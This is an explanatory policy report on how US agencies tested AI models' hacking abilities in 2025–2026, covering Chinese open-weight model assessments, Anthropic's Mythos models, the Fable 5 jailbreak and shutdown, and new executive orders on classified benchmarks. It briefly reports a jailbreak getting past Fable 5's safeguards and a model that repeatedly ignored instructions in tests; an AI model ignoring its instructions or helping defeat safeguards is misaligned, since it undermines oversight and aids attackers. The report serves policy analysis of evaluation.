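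Two other bodies tested the model in October. Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading models. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which scores for hacking ability do not measure. Japan's AI safety institute found that the model was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Z.ai's 54.4% is also more than double the Center's scores for GLM-5.2, so the company does not seem to have exaggerated the improvement much.

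### Which scores can be compared

The Center changed its hacking tests twice in a year, so not all of its scores can be compared directly. The 2025 scores for DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking are comparable because the Center used the same method for both. The CTF-Archive-Diamond scores from May and July 2026 are also comparable because both rounds used the same agent software and token budget.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the Center's assessment of 8 July and 24.4% in the joint assessment of 23 July. With standard errors of about 0.9, the three-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce, so the two teams probably set up the test differently. The difference hardly affects the comparison with the American models, which scored 76%, but it matters a good deal for Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2. That lead is eight points within the joint assessment and would be eleven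 using GLM-5.2's earlier score.

Item response theory can partly solve this problem. Several models have results on both old and new tests, which makes it possible to link the tests on one scale. The Center's hacking scale still includes old Cybench and CVE-Bench results for that reason. But the link is weak for Kimi K3, which has results on only one benchmark.

The Center's lags of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and four months for GLM-5.2 do not show a trend, because the first covered all subjects and the second only hacking. Across all subjects, the lags were eight months and six. UK AISI measured only hacking and did find a downward trend. It reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches its figure for the later GLM-5.3 using an index from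 the research group Epoch AI.

These estimates agree well enough to conclude that open-weight models reached a given level of hacking ability roughly half a year after the best closed models. Defenders therefore have about that long to prepare once a closed model shows a new ability, and less if the next Chinese model arrives early. The lag measures how old an American model was when a Chinese one matched it, so it doesn't predict when Chinese models will match today's American ones.

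### How long the assessments take

The next table gives the time from a model's announcement to the Center's publication.

| Model | Announced | Assessment published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | about 8 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
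| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 days |

The delay for GLM-5.3 was only about 20 days if counted from the release of its weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro is missing because the Center did not give the model's release date, but the Center tested it in April and published the results on 1 May.

*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, proposed that the Commerce Department publish an assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release. The Center has never come close to that. According to CAISI (2026), the GLM-5.2 assessment was complete on 8 July and published on 17 July. Even without that nine-day wait, it would have taken 22 days. The Kimi K3 assessment took a week because the testers did less, and they called it preliminary.

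Three days is probably too short for more than a few automatic tests, because staff have to get a very large model running properly before they can trust its scores. A quick preliminary result followed by a full one would be more realistic. The joint Kimi K3 test shows that the Center can produce a quick preliminary result, at least with British help.

Private companies were sometimes faster than the Center. Nine days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep. Attackers had access to the model for a month before the Center published, while the public had to rely on results like these.

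### Objections to the rankings

Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models, a better result than the Center's. Their benchmarks covered investigating security incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, while the Center's covered exploits and capture-the-flag puzzles. The results can therefore both be right, in which case the Center's hacking score mainly reflects the skills at which GLM-5.2 is weaker.

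Both of the main hacking benchmarks in the Center's GLM-5.2 assessment are public, so outsiders can inspect the tests and repeat them. Using public benchmarks also creates a risk of contamination. The Center's best protection against this is a private benchmark called PortBench, but it tests software engineering, not hacking.

Elicitation is a harder problem. The Center used the sampling settings that Z.ai recommended, and for mathematics it added a few lines of instructions from the company, without which scores were 5 to 10% lower. In the hacking tests, the Center ran every model with the same standard agent software. This treated the models equally, but software that suits one model may lower another's score. A fixed budget may have lowered o1's score in 2024, and it could lower Kimi K3's if that model needs more tokens than its rivals for each step of an attack.

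Testers cannot easily tell how much this matters without spending more. They could run one Chinese and one American model with several budgets and kinds of agent software to see whether the gap shrinks. Until someone does, the scores for Chinese models are best read as lower bounds, and the lags as possibly slightly overstated.

The comparison also overstates the American closed models' practical advantage for criminals, because the Center tested them with their outer filters off and the public gets them with the filters on. GPT-5.5 is better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but it may refuse a criminal's request, while GLM-5.2 will comply or can be retrained until it does.

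The Center is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports, so readers would be right to be suspicious when it finds that American products are better, faster and safer. When the Center published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

The Center's data are more reliable than its press release. In September 2025 the Center found that a comparable American model was 35% cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, and its estimate that the model lags by four months in hacking is at the short end of UK AISI's range, so it did not favor American companies. Figures from Irregular, Epoch AI and even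 Z.ai itself put the Chinese models behind the American leaders. Political pressure could more easily affect which findings the Center publishes at all.

### The missing findings on propaganda

The two assessments of 2025 covered political content as well as hacking. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not cover political content.

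Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained about this to Lutnick in a letter of 13 August 2026 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna pointed out that, under the Action Plan, the Center was to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". He asked for answers by 1 September on whether the Center would test for this in future and why officials had, according to press reports, blocked other assessments.

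Khanna was right that the findings had disappeared. The letter is less convincing in linking their absence to the Center's lack of a permanent director, because the first assessment without them appeared on 1 May, while Chris Fall was director. He resigned in July. Under the Action Plan, the Center need only publish such evaluations "as appropriate", so officials can test for propaganda without publishing the results.

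The Center did not explain the omission in any of the three assessments, so readers cannot tell whether it stopped testing for propaganda or stopped publishing the results. A small staff that has to assess a new model every month or two could reasonably decide that hacking matters more than propaganda, particularly as the models improve. The Kimi K3 test was about hacking from the start. Lack of time is not an obvious reason for the omission in the GLM-5.2 assessment, which ran to 21 pages and included mathematics competitions and questions about biology.

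## Claude Mythos and the government's response, April to July 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. It had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company gave three examples:

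- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it
- a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times
- several flaws in the Linux kernel that the model combined to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine

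The maintainers had already fixed these three. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the details in April. Until then, outsiders have to trust Anthropic about most of the thousands of flaws.

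Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use. Attackers and defenders can use the same skill, and Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, so it wanted defenders to start repairing their software first. About 200 firms had access by early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

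### How large the advance was

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking tests and that its release had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), reaches different conclusions about finding flaws and exploiting them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of exploitation ability. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good would have arrived in about November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

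Epoch AI also gave two reasons why the two models had looked equal. Several benchmarks in early comparisons were close to saturated, and some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April.

The British results illustrate how much a model's performance can depend on the version tested. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to take over The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, and that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, the institute's simulated industrial control system. But Epoch AI cites a British result in which the April version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

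The evidence on finding flaws is weaker because no benchmark for it was still hard enough to distinguish the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded for 21 notable organisations. The count was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. However, these organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws, partly with Anthropic's credits, and an older model might have found many of the same ones on the same budget.

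The experience of curl, a data-transfer program, supports this explanation. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview then found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security startup AISLE also claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is less convincing, since recognising a flaw somebody else has found is presumably easier than discovering it. However, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers.

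Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview showed a clear jump in exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. It did think the model's low rate of false alarms would benefit defenders. Mythos Preview can often write an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real, so people waste less time checking its reports.

### What federal testers knew, and when

A company official told Axios that Anthropic had briefed CISA and NIST on the model (*Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*, 2026). But the government was in a legal fight with the company. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 27 February President Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the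 Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge temporarily blocked Trump's order on 26 March.

Some agencies used the model anyway. Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026), summarising a Politico story, reports that the Center was testing the model's hacking ability by 14 April, a week after the announcement. The story does not establish whether the tests began before the announcement. The NSA was also using Mythos Preview, even though its parent, the Defense Department, was arguing in court that Anthropic was a security risk.

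CISA had to wait much longer for access to the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the agency had been briefed but had no access. It got full access only in June, about two months after the launch, and the White House had still not set clear rules for using the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). During those two months, CISA had to advise banks, power companies and waterworks about the model without being able to try it.

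The public learned far more about Mythos Preview from the British government than from the American one. UK AISI published a full account of its testing, including the model's 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. The Center published scores for Mythos Preview on 17 July, but as a comparison in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

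One reason was that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the Center in June to stop publishing its reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Gizmodo. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about these reports on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The GLM-5.2 assessment came out three weeks later, so the ban either was short or did not cover Chinese models.

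### The agreements of May 2026

While Washington was arguing about Mythos, the Center gained access to more companies' models. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements cover testing before release, including classified testing, assessment after release, and joint research. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards.

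NIST also said that the Center had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on advanced models still unreleased. That is about two a month since the first agreements in August 2024, which is a lot for a small office. But NIST did not say what counts as one evaluation, which models the Center had tested, or how many tests concerned hacking. The Center appears to have published full reports on only two American models it tested before release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both from 2024.

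Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Rozen (2026) reported on 11 May, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the link first led to an error message and later to the Center's home page. The department and the White House did not immediately explain why. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* connected the removal with a struggle between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and industry-friendly officials over who should regulate AI. The testing continued, according to two people who spoke to Transformer, an AI policy publication, for a July article.

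The government's dispute with Anthropic in June was about safeguards, and testing a model without its safeguards does not show how hard they are to defeat.

### The shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was essentially the same model with more safeguards. When its users asked about hacking or biology, Anthropic's software passed their questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

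Within three days, Amazon told the White House that one of its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at Anthropic, that on 12 June the administration gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". At about 5:30 that evening, Commerce Secretary Lutnick followed with a letter prohibiting Anthropic from giving any foreign national access without a licence, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees.

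The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The table shows how long the limits lasted on these models and on OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6.

| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to selected defenders | Released to the public | – |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone | – |
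| 26 June | Back for more than 100 US institutions | Still off | Limited to partners the government approved |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted | Still limited |
| 1 July | Anthropic and the government discuss wider access | Back worldwide | Still limited |

### The legal basis

Lutnick used export control law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it confidentially that it needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's action was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

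Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds Lutnick's legal argument weak. In his letter, he cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but his restrictions covered foreigners from every country. He also cited a law that permits "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

It is harder to say whether answering someone's prompt exports anything. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if it "releases" the technology or code. Fable users see the model's answers but not its parameters or code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

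Users can partly copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The government could cite this in reply, but the possibility of such slow copying should not make every answer an export. By analogy, the rule on exports inside the country excludes the machine code of ordinary programs, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government and called the framework "facially plausible". The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helps someone build such software might therefore itself be an export. But this theory covers only dangerous answers, so it would justify a total ban only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them.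 Rozenshtein also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

Export controls were also an odd way to deal with a jailbreak, which works equally well for American and foreign criminals. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have complied with the letter and still left the jailbreak available to every American user.

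### The administration's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the government's response. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when officials asked the company to fix it or withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Senior officials told Politico that they had imposed export controls as a last resort, after spending hours asking the company to work with them.

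Concern about Chinese access was a second motive. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a fear that China might use the model or copy it through distillation. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) adds that officials worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. These concerns help explain the use of export law, but not the ban on allies and on Anthropic's own researchers.

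Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow. The company said it had exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities that the government knew about before the release, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. It warned that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that requiring this of everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

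The Center could have tested the point in dispute by running the jailbreak on Fable 5, putting the same requests to GPT-5.5 and comparing how much each would help an attacker. If it did so, the government has not published the result. Anthropic's argument is strong if the outputs were equally useful, but a model that is better at exploitation may help an attacker more even when both models find the same flaws.

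### How much influence the Center had

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the Center was only "peripherally involved". The Center's staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fall was not among the seven officials Politico listed as taking part in the first discussions. He had technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

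BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave a different account to a House committee in July, saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of another part of the Commerce Department and named the Center, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that no other departments had conducted a review and said the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

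These accounts can both be true. The Center may well have found that Mythos 5 was dangerous without safeguards, and senior officials may then have decided that one jailbreak of Fable 5 justified a shutdown. In S&P Global's report of the hearing, Kessler did not claim that the Center had confirmed the jailbreak or recommended the ban. Kessler also had reason to emphasise the technical basis, because members of both parties were criticising how BIS made decisions.

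The timing supports Transformer's account. The ban came three days after the release, and the final confrontation took only hours, which left little time to reproduce a jailbreak and compare it with other models. However, Transformer relies partly on unnamed sources and cannot rule out that the Center's advice reached Lutnick privately. The public evidence shows that the Center did not make the decision, but not how much its findings influenced it.

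Transformer also points out that Anthropic's safety report for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lists several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the Center. OpenAI's report for GPT-5.6 does the same. The difference may reflect what each company chose to publish.

### How the limits ended

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, writing in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place". *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the letter also let foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic use it. Transformer reported that Bessent and Wiles had pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

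Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. The published conditions don't include a required test result, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, so another developer could not use them to work out how secure its own model has to be.

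The ban also did some damage to security. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign AI safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. The US government had particular reason to worry about this because British testers were publishing most of what outsiders could learn about the model's hacking ability.

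### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced on 26 June that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. It planned a wider release in the following weeks. The company limited access at the administration's request, and no export control letter to OpenAI is publicly known. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Transformer's July article describes the administration as "delaying then approving" the model, with the Center again playing only a minor role.

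OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen the government force its main rival's best models offline. Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on 2 June, invites developers to show the government their models before release. In the July hearing, Kessler made the threat explicit by saying companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that route. Developers may reasonably doubt that the scheme is voluntary.

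### The senators' letter

On 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, sent the administration a letter with nine questions about access to advanced models (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The senators accepted that the government might have had real security concerns, but called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

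Several of the questions concerned testing. The senators asked what part the Center, the NSA and CISA each play in judging a model's risk, and whether independent experts could help with the benchmarks. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a repairable flaw from an ability too dangerous to release, and how a company could submit technical evidence or appeal.

The senators argued on economic grounds that customers who fear another sudden shutdown will choose Chinese models. They cited the share price of one Chinese AI company, already under American trade restrictions, which roughly doubled after the ban. Investors evidently expected the company to benefit, but a share price does not show that any customer switched. The senators had a stronger case for a law with clear standards, which Anthropic also wanted. Days before the ban, Amodei had proposed letting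 the government block a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

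## The June 2026 executive order and the classified hacking benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directed agencies to create, by 1 August, a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary scheme through which developers would let officials examine their best models before release. Agencies were already working on this more orderly procedure when the government forced Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline on 12 June.

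### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the order makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible. They have to consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and, through the head of NIST, the Commerce Department. The procedure in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has five steps:

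1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to assess AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department.
4. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
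5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can improve the security of essential services.

The third step is ambiguous because "such a determination" could mean the choice of threshold, the finding that a particular model has passed it, or both. NIST, the Center's parent agency, has a say in how the benchmark works, but the director does not have to consult it at this step, so it has no guaranteed say in which models pass.

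The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply with the order. The period ends when trusted partners, rather than the public, get the model. If partners have it for four weeks before the public release, officials who take the full 30 days will first see it about two months before the public does. The Center took about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2, so 30 days is probably enough for one careful round of tests, but not for much follow-up if the results are surprising.

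The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This clause applies only to section 3 and did not affect the government's powers under other laws. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used one of those powers, export control, ten days later.

The order also created a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. The White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE. In addition, the order directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The NSA's finding can therefore affect which tools defenders receive, as well as which models officials review.

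The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that it did not make clear what resources the agencies would have to develop the benchmark. The Service also warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the reviews are too short. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could also attract hackers.

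### The draft of May 2026

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks had raised concerns. BGR, a lobbying firm, found two notable differences between the draft and the signed order in the section on frontier models. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a covered model, which some in the industry had wanted to cut to 14. The signed order also routed consultation with NIST through the Secretary of Commerce, while the draft went directly to NIST's director.

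The rest of the order changed little from the leaked draft. The scheme was already voluntary in that draft, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, and PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* shows that the draft also included the classified benchmark. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

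The shorter period matters for testing because in 90 days, testers could find a serious problem, wait for the developer to fix it and test the model again. But developers were releasing new frontier models every few weeks or months, so a company that gave the government the full 90 days might have had a better model ready before its partners received the first one.

### From the Center to the NSA

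The order settled part of a dispute over who should test models. The Washington Post's sources called the dispute in May between Commerce Department officials and national security aides a "knife fight", according to *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had proposed an evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Uren thought this made a lot of sense because the intelligence agencies know hacking well. But Uren argued that they should not control model assessment entirely, because AI may also help people make biological and chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality.

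The order follows this advice in one respect, since the classified benchmark covers only hacking. The order does not mention the Center. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls it a significant choice to give an intelligence agency the lead in evaluating commercial AI.

President Biden had already ordered the NSA to develop classified testing in 2024, so the larger change in the 2026 order was that a test result now had a formal consequence. The Center's finding that a model was good at hacking had not required any action, but the same finding by the NSA's director now places the model in a category that determines who should see it first.

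The move also reduced what outsiders can learn. The Center's reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 described the tasks, the number of attempts and the margins of error, so readers could recalculate the results and see how small the differences between the models were. Even AI companies receive the NSA's assessments only "as appropriate".

The NSA also uses the models it assesses, and was using Mythos Preview in April. This probably makes it a better tester, because its staff break into foreign networks and know what a real intrusion requires. It also gives the agency a reason, unrelated to protecting the public, to want early access.

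### What NSPM-11 added

Trump signed a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on 5 June. Most of it concerns how military and intelligence agencies should adopt AI, but White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also includes several instructions about testing:

- By early September, officials were to plan more computing power for national security agencies, including secure facilities and an "AI test range", if Congress provides the money.
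- By early October, the NSA's AI Security Center and others were to form partnerships with willing companies, which could include joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff and shared intelligence about threats.
- Also by early October, the NSA's director, acting for the Defense Department, and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI, for publication "where appropriate".
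- Officials were to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help when needed.

These instructions address shortages of computing power, secure facilities and people. But the test range depends on money that Congress may not provide. The standard methods seem intended mainly for checking AI that the agencies use, so the methods may reveal little about the hacking benchmark even if officials publish them.

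NSPM-11 also replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024, which had required other agencies to share their evaluation results with the Center. The public text of NSPM-11 has no such rule and does not mention the Center, and the Commerce Secretary is not among the 15 officials to whom Trump addressed it. The Center still had its instructions from Lutnick and the AI Action Plan, but it lost its clearest claim to see the NSA's results. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may have restored part of that claim.

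One provision seems aimed at Anthropic, though it names no company. It requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to switch off an AI system the military depends on. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". Under such an exception, the NSA could keep testing a company's models after the company's other contracts had ended.

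### The halt on the Center's public reports

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the Center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Center would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some in the administration complained that the order gave a new group work the Center was already doing.

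Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and supported the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure. But he argued that open findings help other researchers and that the Center had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models through its reports. He asked the administration to let the Center publish "to the extent possible". His office released the letter on 30 June.

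The Center nevertheless published assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, between July and September. The reported halt may have applied only to American models, or officials may have approved the Chinese assessments one by one. The Center published the GLM-5.2 assessment nine days after completing it, which is consistent with an extra round of approval but does not prove there was one. Officials may instead have lifted the halt, but then the Center would probably have resumed reports on American models too, and it appears to have published no full report on one since 2024.

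There are practical reasons to treat American and Chinese models differently. An American developer lends the Center an unreleased model under an agreement and may have trade secrets to protect. Anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, so withholding the Center's results would hide little from an attacker. Publishing those results also served the administration's aim of promoting American AI. However, the GLM-5.2 assessment included hacking scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so officials evidently did not think every score for an American model was too dangerous to publish.

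### The framework that only companies could read

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was ready by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official would not describe its contents and said that calling things unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

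Officials briefed a larger group, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, the next day (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Uninvited companies could not find out what was in the framework, and neither the public nor America's allies knew whether foreign governments could become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

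People at the briefings told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If this account is right, the framework's definition differs from the order's, which depends on hacking ability alone. An American open-weight model could pass the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the scheme.

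Leaving open models out of the framework is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall them after release. American companies release open models too, although Chinese developers would probably not have submitted theirs. On 5 August the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

The people at the briefings also said that the government would keep a model under review in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it, and involve officials from several agencies. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testers would then examine a version close to the one users will get, but the developer would have little time to fix a serious problem. "Employees" would have limited access during the review, which Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping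 its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict companies' internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier proposals for regulating AI had overlooked.

Small and open-source developers worried that customers would prefer models that appeared to have government approval. Firms that had not attended a briefing might also decline to take part because they knew too little about the terms, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

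The secrecy drew criticism from both opponents and supporters of regulation. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes nearly the same charge. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen groups, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked the White House in September to publish the framework.

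### The records lawsuit

On 7 August the non-profit group Protect Democracy sent Freedom of Information Act requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, the names of those taking part and the legal authority for it. It sued all four agencies on 1 September.

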